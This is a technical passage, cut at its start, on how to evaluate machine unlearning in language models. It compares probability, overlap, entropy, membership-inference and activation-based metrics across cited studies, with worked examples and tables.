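$$s_t = \frac{\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the next token is drawn at random from the model's predicted distribution. The mean $\mu_t$ is the negative entropy of that distribution. The method then averages the lowest K% of these adjusted scores. A token with a probability of 0.05 counts as surprising where another token is far more likely, and as fairly typical where thousands of tokens are about equally likely.

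### A fact inside a ten-token answer

Suppose the question asks where an invented novelist was born, and the reference answer is "Lisbon is where the novelist Ana Duarte was born." Counting each word and the full stop as one token, the answer has ten tokens, and only "Lisbon" carries the fact. The original model gives all ten a probability of 0.95. Three unlearning methods change the first prediction and leave the other nine alone:

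- Replacement gives "Porto" a probability of 0.999 and "Lisbon" 0.001.
- Flattening gives 1,000 city names, including "Lisbon", a probability of 0.001 each.
- Refusal gives "Sorry" 0.50, "Lisbon" 0.45 and one other token the remaining 0.05.

In the table, Min-K% uses the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability, which is two tokens here. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten randomly sampled answers begins with "Lisbon". The original model's entropy is again calculated with the remaining 0.05 of probability on a single token.

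| Model | Greedy answer begins with | Normalised answer probability | Min-K% | Entropy of first prediction | "Lisbon" in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Lisbon" | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Almost 100% |
| Replacement | "Porto" | 0.48 | −3.48 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Flattening | Tie between 1,000 cities | 0.48 | −3.48 | 6.91 | 1% |
| Refusal | "Sorry" | 0.88 | −0.42 | 0.86 | 99.7% |

After replacement, the model almost never produces the fact, but the normalised probability is still $(0.95^9 \times 0.001)^{1/10} \approx 0.48$, because the nine easy tokens make up nine tenths of the average. In a 50-token answer with one token at 0.001 and the rest at 0.95, it would be 0.83. Min-K% changes much more because it discards most of the easy tokens.

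After refusal, the greedy answer omits the fact, but the normalised probability is $(0.95^9 \times 0.45)^{1/10} \approx 0.88$, close to the original. Min-K% also falls only slightly, from −0.05 to −0.42. Both measures correctly show that the model still gives the fact a high probability, which an evaluator who reads only the greedy answer would miss.

Neither measure distinguishes replacement from flattening, but entropy does. However, entropy is lower after replacement than in the original model, the same problem that confident wrong labels cause in image classifiers. Min-K%++ also separates the two cases. Its score for "Lisbon" is −31.6 after replacement, because nearly all the probability is on another token. After nearly even flattening, "Lisbon" is about as likely as the typical token, so the score is much closer to zero, even though the model has lost the fact just as thoroughly.

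One fact token in ten is a realistic proportion. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that express the target knowledge in a model's answers. These made up 9.3% of tokens for forget-set questions in RWKU, a benchmark about real people, and 15.0% in MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. They also measured how far an unlearning method moved the model's predictions from the original ones, and found an average divergence of 0.77 where the model was about to state a fact and 0.25 elsewhere. Even within a fact, most of the change was in the first token. If a method disrupts "Stephen" but leaves "King" almost certain once "Stephen" is given, the second token dilutes the average further.

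Measures of the generated text have a similar weakness. Maini and colleagues compare greedy answers with the reference using ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. The wrong answer "Porto is where the novelist Ana Duarte was born" shares eight of the reference's nine words, so it scores 0.89.

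### Greedy and sampled answers

Greedy decoding shows which token is ahead but not by how much. In the refusal example, "Sorry" leads by only five percentage points, and the model gives away the fact in 45% of samples. If a model reveals a fact with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent sample has a 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak in 100 samples is about 63%. Many chatbots sample their answers, so a user who asks the same question repeatedly may obtain information that a test using greedy decoding would miss.

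The greedy answer can also stay the same when the probabilities have changed a lot, so an evaluator who checks only that answer would conclude that nothing had changed. Suppose a flattened model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 2% and every other city slightly less. The greedy answer still begins with "Lisbon", although 98% of samples begin with something else.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that tests that use greedy decoding can falsely indicate successful unlearning. They propose estimating properties of the whole distribution of answers, with bounds that hold with high probability. In a simple version, the evaluator draws 300 independent samples. If none reveals the fact, the leak rate for that prompt and sampling temperature is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

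Experiments by Zare Zade and colleagues on questions about real people show that a model's answers and its output probabilities can diverge widely. Refusal training trains the model to reply with phrases such as "Sorry, I don't know". Entropy maximisation trains it to spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the reference answers relative to the original model.

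| Model | Overlap with the reference answer | Normalised answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7% | 39.0% |
| Refusal training | 2.6% | 31.6% |
| Entropy maximisation | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| NPO | 42.3% | 5.9% |

Refusal training and entropy maximisation have nearly the same overlap, but refusal training leaves answer probability more than 100 times higher. The refusal-trained model also stopped answering related questions that it was supposed to keep answering. Its overlap on those questions fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while the probability of the correct answers fell only from 33.8% to 32.1%. The model had probably kept most of that knowledge and learned to refuse.

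A model with an answer probability of 31.6% can reveal the answer far less than a third of the time when sampled, because the calculation supplies the correct start of the answer and the model may almost never start that way. In the Lisbon example, the normalised probability was 0.48 but the leak rate was one in a thousand. The unnormalised probability of the whole answer is closer to what a user would see, although it covers only one wording. It was 0.28 after refusal and 0.0006 after replacement.

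Answer probability can also be low when a model knows the answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, used TOFU's questions about real authors, which the model should still be able to answer after unlearning. Before unlearning, its answers had an overlap of 0.886 with the reference answers, but the probability of those reference answers was only 0.058, perhaps because the model tends to phrase them differently. They then applied gradient ascent to a forget set that included invented facts the model had never trained on. The probability fell by 93%, to 0.004, but the overlap fell by only 15%, to 0.750. The model would seem to have lost nearly everything it knew about real authors if it were judged by probability alone.

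A lower probability on the forget set also doesn't always reflect targeted forgetting. In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the developer removed only some of the memorised facts about each person. The probability of the requested facts fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability fell to 0.624 for facts about the same people that were not in the request, and to 0.658 for facts about other people. Since the last two figures are so close, general damage to the model probably caused most of the drop for the omitted facts.

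### Next-token entropy and lexical entropy

Papers on language models use "entropy" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. Next-token entropy is the same measure as for image classifiers, applied to the vocabulary instead of the labels. Lexical entropy measures how varied the words are in the text that it has generated. Zare Zade and colleagues call the lexical version "Token Entropy" and define it as

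$$\frac{-\sum_w f_w \log_2 f_w}{\log_2 n}$$

where $n$ is the number of generated tokens and $f_w$ is the share of them that are the token $w$. Ten different words score 1, and the same word ten times scores 0. The researchers use it to detect repetitive gibberish.

Entropy maximisation raises next-token entropy by design, but in the experiment it lowered lexical entropy from 89.6% to 16.5%. When a distribution is nearly flat, tiny differences determine which token ranks first, and greedy decoding can pick the same token repeatedly. Refusal training brought lexical entropy to 100%, because a short refusal rarely repeats a word. A reader who took the metric's name, "Token Entropy", to mean uncertainty would conclude that the refusing model was the most uncertain and that entropy maximisation had made its model more confident.

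The choice of entropy also affects the ranking of methods. Zare Zade and colleagues combine five scores for the forget set, including lexical entropy, into a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Entropy maximisation gets 48.1 and their own method 79.6. Without lexical entropy, the same formula gives about 92.5 and 77.1, so the order reverses. Including lexical entropy makes sense if users will read the answers, but the combined score then measures readability as well as forgetting.

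Their method trains the model to imitate a blurred copy of itself. The copy is blurred by raising the temperature in its attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Moderate blurring lowers the probability of tokens that carry facts much more than that of grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Above a temperature of about 4, the copy almost always produces gibberish. On the questions about real people, the trained model's answers still overlapped with the reference answers by 30.3%, far more than after entropy maximisation, but its lexical entropy was 91.4%.

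Xu and colleagues add a third usage by reporting "fluency", a weighted entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the generated text, alongside next-token entropy at the position of the fact. Unlearning is meant to raise the next-token entropy but keep fluency high, because fluency describes ordinary writing.

### Entropy as a sign of missing knowledge

Xu and colleagues argue that entropy at that position is a better sign of missing knowledge than the probability of the top-ranked token. They had GPT-5.5 invent 50 facts in the style of RWKU and compared the model's predictions on these with its predictions on 50 real facts. To score each signal, they divided its mean difference between real and invented facts by the standard deviation of that difference.

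| Signal at the fact position | Real facts | Invented facts | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | 1.42 | 3.96 | 1.94 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Combined probability of the top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 | 1.94 |

Entropy beats top-token probability by a small margin. If the differences were normally distributed, entropy would order about 97% of the pairs correctly and top-token probability about 93%, a gap of about two pairs out of 50. The combined probability of the top five tokens does as well as entropy, so the results support using more of the distribution rather than entropy in particular.

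The invented facts are also an imperfect substitute for a retrained model. A model retrained without one biography of a famous novelist may still know the novelist's birthplace from other texts, and should then be confident about it. Facts written by GPT-5.5 may differ from real ones in other ways, such as containing rarer names.

Xu and colleagues use entropy in training. Their method, KARU, applies reinforcement learning to answers the model generates. For questions in the forget set, each token that expresses the target knowledge receives a reward of −1, and each token of a refusal receives +1. Another term raises next-token entropy, but only at the tokens that express the target knowledge, whereas the entropy maximisation tested by Zare Zade and colleagues flattens the probability distribution at every token of the answer.

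In one version of the experiment, adding the entropy term reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten facts from 25.6% to 22.1%. It also reduced the overlap on related questions that the model should still answer, from 70.4% to 65.3%. Training more often on retained examples similar to the forgotten ones then raised the overlap on these related questions to 71.1%.

KARU also produced higher entropy at the fact tokens than the competing methods, but this is weak evidence of better forgetting because its training rewards higher entropy. The entropy term also has no target value. Entropy averaged 3.96 nats for invented facts, but it can reach 11.8 nats with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A model pushed well past 3.96 would be more uncertain than one that had never been trained on the fact. This kind of over-forgetting made Bad Teacher's photographs easy to identify.

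Xu and colleagues save computation by calculating entropy from only the most likely tokens. They show that the error is small when those tokens hold nearly all the probability, a condition that is hardest to meet when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. For invented facts, the top five tokens held only 51% of the probability on average, and the entropy of a distribution over five tokens cannot exceed 1.61 nats. An evaluator who can see only the top few probabilities will therefore underestimate the uncertainty of a model whose output distribution has been flattened.

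### PrivLeak and its sign

The MUSE benchmark has a measure that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test whether a model can still repeat a forgotten text word for word, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether a membership attack can tell forgotten texts from unseen ones. For the attack they compute Min-K% on both groups, take the AUC, and define

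$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Zero is ideal. They state that a large positive value indicates over-forgetting and a large negative one under-forgetting. This is the reverse of what the formula gives with the usual AUC, which is higher when forgotten texts look more like training data. A model that has forgotten nothing might have a usual AUC of 0.99, which would make PrivLeak +98% if the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. The stated signs fit only if the AUC runs the other way and gives the chance that the forgotten text looks *less* familiar. If $A$ is the usual AUC, the formula then becomes

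$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{1 - A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

and the unchanged model scores −98%. Anyone who computes PrivLeak with standard software should check the direction on the original model, which ought to come out negative.

The sign of PrivLeak provides information that the generated answers do not. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compares several methods on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own outputs, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction. The last column converts PrivLeak to the usual AUC, assuming the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5.

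| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Normalised answer probability | PrivLeak | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.28 | 0.005 | +51% | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.30 | 0.207 | −79% | 0.89 |
| RMU | 0.04 | 0.003 | +64% | 0.18 |

Models unlearned with GradDiff and UNDIAL reproduce about equally little of the forgotten answers. But the GradDiff model assigns the forgotten examples far too low a probability and the UNDIAL model assigns them far too high a probability, and an attacker could exploit either error.

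A PrivLeak near zero does not prove that an unlearned model matches the retrained one. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GradDiff scored −2.4%, but TOFU's statistical test on the Truth Ratios still separated that model from the retrained one, with a p-value of about $8 \times 10^{-12}$. PrivLeak can also pass through zero between opposite failures. On MUSE's news articles, GradDiff scored −88%, and adding Tang and Khanna's training term raised the score to +99.7%. They report that reducing the term's weight moves the score back through zero. A developer with a retrained model could therefore tune PrivLeak to zero and leave other differences in place, as happened with forget accuracy in image classifiers.

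### Limits of membership tests on language models

Benchmarks like these fine-tune a model on a small set of texts until it has memorised them, so membership attacks work well. Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and found severe leakage after all but one. Hayes and colleagues, who also used fine-tuning, found similarly strong attacks on PaLM 2.

Text from pretraining, the initial training on a huge general collection, is much harder to detect. A model may process each document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so each leaves only a faint trace. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025)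 adapted LiRA, a stronger attack, to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and many of its decisions about individual texts varied so much across training runs that they were no better than coin flips.

A weak attack makes failed unlearning look successful. If the attack's AUC for a pretraining document is 0.55 on the original model and 0.50 on the retrained model, leaving the original model unchanged gives a PrivLeak of −10%. That is closer to zero than the scores of all three methods in the table above.

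Mismatched unseen text causes the opposite error, as mismatched photographs do. Evaluators often need text that a model has certainly not trained on, and the easiest choice is text published after the model's training data was collected. But newer text contains new names and events, so the model would have a higher loss on it than on older text even if it had trained on neither. Duan and colleagues attribute the apparent success of some attacks to such differences in date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers could outperform the leading attacks on commonly used test sets without ever querying the model.

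Lee and colleagues reduce the problem for news by dividing BBC articles at random into forget, retain and unseen sets. They also acknowledge that differences between the sets can move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5, and PrivLeak subtracts that baseline. The correction is only partial because the formula also divides by that baseline. Suppose the unlearned model's usual AUC is 0.10 higher than the retrained model's. With matched texts, the two AUCs might be 0.60 and 0.50, which gives a PrivLeak of −20%. With newer unseen texts, they might be 0.90 and 0.80, which gives −50%. If a request covers everything an author has written, there is also no unseen text by that author to compare with.

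Overlap between documents complicates the interpretation further. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, give the example of a model trained on two newspapers' reports of the same event, only one of which the developer may keep using. After unlearning, the model can legitimately remain confident about the facts that both reports contain, so a low loss on the removed article is not necessarily a leak. They propose removing only what the article adds to the retained text, and they prove a limit on how familiar it can still look:

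$$|S(u,u) - S(u,r)| \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\gamma(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{I}$$

Here $S(u,u)$ is the average loss on the removed text $u$ given its own earlier words, and $S(u,r)$ is the loss on the same tokens given the earlier words of a retained text $r$ instead. The quantity $I$ measures how much adding the removed text shifts the model's average predictions, $\alpha$ is the retained share of the texts compared, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the average probabilities of the removed text's tokens.

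The proof limits the loss gap that a model-confidence attack can use, and the limit shrinks as $I$ approaches zero, but it is loose for text with rare words. If one token has a probability of 0.001 and the two kinds of text are equally common, $I$ must be below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats. The proof also compares two contexts in the same model, so a small gap between them does not guarantee that the loss matches a retrained model's.

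## Which language-model signals detect retained knowledge

Probability, word overlap and membership scores often conflict for the same language model. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether each metric gives the right result on models whose training history they know.

### Models with known answers

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 60 versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Thirty were trained on 400 of TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors, sometimes rewritten as biographies or paraphrases. The other thirty were trained on similar text without those facts. For each metric, the researchers computed an AUC, which they call faithfulness: the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model that wasn't. ROUGE overlap had an AUC of 0.79, so in about a fifth of the pairs the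 model that had never been trained on the facts scored higher. Such a model can still match much of the wording of the correct answer, as the "Porto" answer did in the previous section.

None of these 60 models had been through unlearning, so faithfulness does not show whether a metric can detect knowledge that a method has merely suppressed. Dorna and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. They left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability. For each metric, they also left out models that did not count as unlearned by that metric.

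In one test, they quantized the models, which means storing the parameters less precisely, here in four bits each. Quantization adds no information about the authors, so a score that rises afterwards was probably too low before. In the other, they briefly trained the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises faster, the model probably still had some of the knowledge. When a higher score means more knowledge, the two measures of robustness are

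$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right)$$

where $m$ is the metric's value and $\Delta$ is its rise during relearning. If quantization raises a score from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q$ is 0.5. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$.

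The table includes two metrics not defined earlier. Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer's beginning the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
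| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability, paraphrased | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Zlib-scaled loss | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE, with a prompt meant to bypass refusals | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
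| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength scores best overall and Min-K%++ worst. The Truth Ratio is the most faithful metric but scores poorly on relearning. Paraphrased probability scores best on relearning but is the least faithful. Dorna and colleagues point out that a metric with a constant value would be perfectly robust and useless, so a high robustness score means little unless the metric is also faithful.

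Loss and normalised probability are the same quantity on different scales, but loss has a faithfulness of 0.93 and normalised probability has 0.82. This is probably because the loss score compares forgotten answers with unseen ones, while the probability metric averages over the forgotten answers alone. Some models give all answers a higher probability than other models do, and comparing with unseen answers removes much of that variation.

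Even a good metric needs a target value, such as the retrained model's score. Dorna and colleagues combined four of the metrics into a forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge. The retrained model scored only 0.31. GradDiff scored 0.97, but its privacy score, which measures how closely its membership results match the retrained model's, was 0.003 out of 1. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.32 for forgetting and 0.63 for privacy. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put GradDiff first, although it over-forgot the most.

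### How far the rankings agree

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, again with TOFU and a small Llama model. They objected that the original robustness formulas penalise only a rise in the score. Quantization can also damage a model's writing and so lower its ROUGE overlap, which the original formula treats as perfect stability. Their versions penalise changes in both directions:

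$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{|m_{\text{after}}| + |m_{\text{before}}|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}$$

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The table compares the metrics the studies share.

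| Metric | Faithfulness: text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Images, 2026 | Overall: text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Images, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | – | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
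| Zlib-scaled loss | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

In both text studies, extraction strength has the best overall score of any metric based on outputs alone, and the Truth Ratio has the highest faithfulness. Min-K%++ is the weakest of the four membership scores in all three studies. Its correction for each prediction's uncertainty doesn't seem to help with short factual answers.

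The overall scores are much less consistent, especially for ROUGE and the Truth Ratio, and the new formulas explain only part of this. The loss score's robustness to quantization rose from 0.48 in the first study to 0.94 in the second. If a metric averages 0.48 under the original formula, the new symmetric formula can give at most 0.65 (2 × 0.48 / 1.48) on the same models. The rest of the increase must have another cause, most likely the different selection of unlearned models, so a robustness score depends on the models tested as well as the metric.

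BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall in the image study, at 0.95. Chen, He and colleagues caution that overlap may work well only when generated and reference answers use similar wording. The most faithful metric, at 0.99, was a statistical test that compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a retrained model, as TOFU does. The study's combined forgetting score is much less convincing because it hardly distinguishes the original model, which trained on the target facts (0.687), from the retrained one, which didn't (0.696). It includes fill-in-the-blank and classification accuracy, whose faithfulness was only 0.63 and 0.60.

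### Measuring knowledge inside the model

Lee, Kim and Jo also tested metrics based on a model's internal activations. They designed one of these themselves, the Unlearning Depth Score, which relies on activation patching. This means copying activations from one model into another. For one fact and one layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probabilities of the tokens that express the fact.
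2. Repeat this with the retrained model's activations at that layer, at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. Record how far the average log-probability drops.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the unlearned model's drop by the retrained model's, and limit the ratio to between 0 and 1.

A ratio near 1 means that the original model can recover the fact no better from the unlearned model's activations than from the retrained model's. A ratio near 0 means that the activations still contain it. The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers:

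$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

Here $r_l$ is the ratio for layer $l$ and $\Delta_l$ is the drop with the retrained model's activations. Layers where that drop is 0.05 or less don't count.

Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on models that had trained on only part of the forget set. It was 0.15 for a model that had never seen 10% of the set, 0.50 for one that had never seen half, and 1 for the retrained model. In the main comparison, the metric had a faithfulness of 0.971 and an overall score of 0.951, the best of the 20 metrics. But it has an advantage over most of the others because it uses the retrained model as a reference. Access to activations does not guarantee a good metric, since one that measures the overall similarity of two models' activations had a faithfulness of 0.65 and an overall score of only 0.05.

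The logit lens came second. It applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens they make most likely. In one refusal-trained model, it gave an erasure score of 0.80 for an author's genre, "historical fiction", while the depth score was 0.21. According to Lee, Kim and Jo, unlearning can change how activations represent a fact so that the output layer can't decode it, but the original model's remaining layers still can.

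A model trained to answer "I don't know" had a depth score of 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions about names, book titles and other details. For nearly all the facts, the training had changed the model's answers without removing the knowledge.

The depth score can't replace membership tests. The best UNDIAL model had a depth score of 0.87, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with and without the facts, but its membership score was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match with the retrained model. The best NPO model had the reverse pattern, with 0.62 for depth and 0.88 for membership. The depth score also can't distinguish over-forgetting from a perfect result, because the ratio can't exceed 1. Evaluators without a retrained model can skip step 2 and use the size of the unlearned model's drop. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full score,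 but the size of the drop has no fixed scale.

### Text related to the forget set

A developer who removes a novel for copyright reasons may also want to remove what the model learned from it. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a metric that indicates successful forgetting on the forget set also does so on related text. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set and used both versions to write new sentences. They kept sentences that fine-tuning had made more likely, as a sign that the model could learn them from the forget set. The sentences also had to be fluent and have internal representations far from those of the forget set.

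They then unlearned a fantasy novel, toxic comments and texts on dangerous biology from three language models, using NPO and RMU. This produced 18 unlearned models, which they evaluated with seven metrics. They called a metric inconsistent if its averages on the original and related text differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1%.

| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Difference in likelihood | Difference in zlib ratio |
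|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 1.36 to 2.13 | −0.11 to 1.61 |
| Dangerous biology | 22 of 42 | 0.28 to 0.98 | −1.56 to −0.92 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 0.05 to 0.70 | −0.63 to 0.23 |

The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive value means the related text appears less forgotten. None of the seven metrics was consistent throughout. For biology, likelihood and the zlib ratio moved in opposite directions on the same sentences.

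These results are good evidence that a score on the forget set may not apply to related text, but weaker evidence that the models kept knowledge from the forget set. The models wrote the new sentences themselves, and the filter removed unlikely ones, so even a model never trained on the novel might predict them more easily than the novel's own text. Testing a model retrained without the novel would show how much of the gap this explains, but Jia and colleagues considered retraining too expensive.

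Their preliminary experiment has a clearer problem. After they made the model unlearn the novel, Min-K% still indicated knowledge of fan fiction based on it. But they had also trained the model on that fan fiction and had not included it in the forget set. Retraining without the novel would still have included the fan fiction, so the Min-K% result may have been correct.

Jia and colleagues limit their test to unlearning that removes knowledge for reasons such as copyright or safety. The test doesn't apply to requests to delete exact records.

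### When the removal itself is detectable

A model that no longer gives an answer may still reveal that a developer removed it, as with the Streisand effect in image classifiers. Mou, Deepak and colleagues measured this on 258 unlearned models, mostly based on Llama 2, in their 2025 conference paper *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (*FUMA*). Most of the models had unlearned a single question and answer. The attacker sees five questions without their answers and has to pick the unlearned one. In the harder version, all five questions are about the same topic.

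| Signal | Correct, mixed topics | Correct, same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter compared with the rest | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly a training step on the question would change each parameter. The adapter is a small set of extra parameters that the developer trains while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Even with 1,000 candidate questions, the adapter comparison found the right one 98% of the time, whereas the loss attack almost never did.

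Mou and colleagues suggest that loss fails because questions differ in difficulty. Subtracting the original model's loss from the unlearned model's corrects for this and raised the success rate from 19.8% to 49.3%. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing the models before and after unlearning exposed more than an ordinary membership attack on the original model. Per-example attacks on image classifiers succeed for a similar reason.

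The 99% figure applies to an unusual situation, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and knows which of them belong to the adapter. With only the gradients outside the adapter, the attack was right 32.7% of the time. The developers had also trained for 600 passes on a single question and answer, which probably left a strong trace. The poor result for loss also applies to a limited case, because the attacker didn't know the correct answers. An evaluator who knows them can use their probabilities, as Hayes and colleagues did successfully on PaLM 2.

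A model's refusals can reveal that knowledge was removed, even to someone without access to its probabilities or parameters. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) measured how many forgotten questions someone could reconstruct from a model's written replies. They compared this with the usual forget-set metrics for three unlearning methods. Of these, DPO trains the model to prefer replies that don't reveal the forgotten answers, and LUNAR steers the model's activations towards those that normally lead it to say it doesn't know. The table shows results averaged over three data sets.

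| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Probability of forgotten answers | Forgotten questions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.23 | 0.61 | 97% |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.61 | 94% |
| LUNAR | 0.12 | 0.64 | 78% |

NPO's answers overlap least with the forgotten ones, but far more of the questions can be reconstructed after NPO than after LUNAR. On one data set, the overlap was zero, yet 96% of the questions could be reconstructed. Across the nine combinations of method and data set, the share of questions reconstructed correlates at about 0.06 with answer overlap and −0.27 with answer probability. With so few combinations, neither correlation differs clearly from zero.

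The reconstructions also included many false positives. Between 43% and 85% of the reconstructed questions were in the forget set, depending on the method and data set. The models had evidently begun to refuse some questions that the developer never asked them to forget.

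## Diagnosing a disagreement

Two measures of the same unlearned model can conflict because they capture different things or because someone made a mistake. Mistakes are easier to find, so an evaluator should look for them first.

### Checking for mistakes

As with PrivLeak, the original model can be used to check a score's direction, because it should score at the "remembered" end of the scale. If it doesn't, either the sign is wrong or the test is too weak to detect anything. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) reports |AUC − 0.5|, which doesn't show whether the model forgot too little or too much, so the raw AUC is needed as well.

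Computing the same scores on a retrained model shows whether the forgotten and unseen examples match, and gives the target for the unlearned model. When the forgotten examples are chosen at random, *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) therefore aims to match the share of them classified as non-members on the retrained model, rather than 100%.

A single training run can also mislead. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. Many papers train one original model and repeat only the unlearning. If an evaluator trains $I$ models and unlearns each $J$ times, the variance of the average result is

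$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Repeating the unlearning on one trained model reduces only the variance between unlearning runs. For UNSIR, a method that damages a class with specially made noise and then repairs the model, the variance in forget accuracy averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one trained model would leave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while averaging one run on each of ten trained models would reduce it to 2.5.

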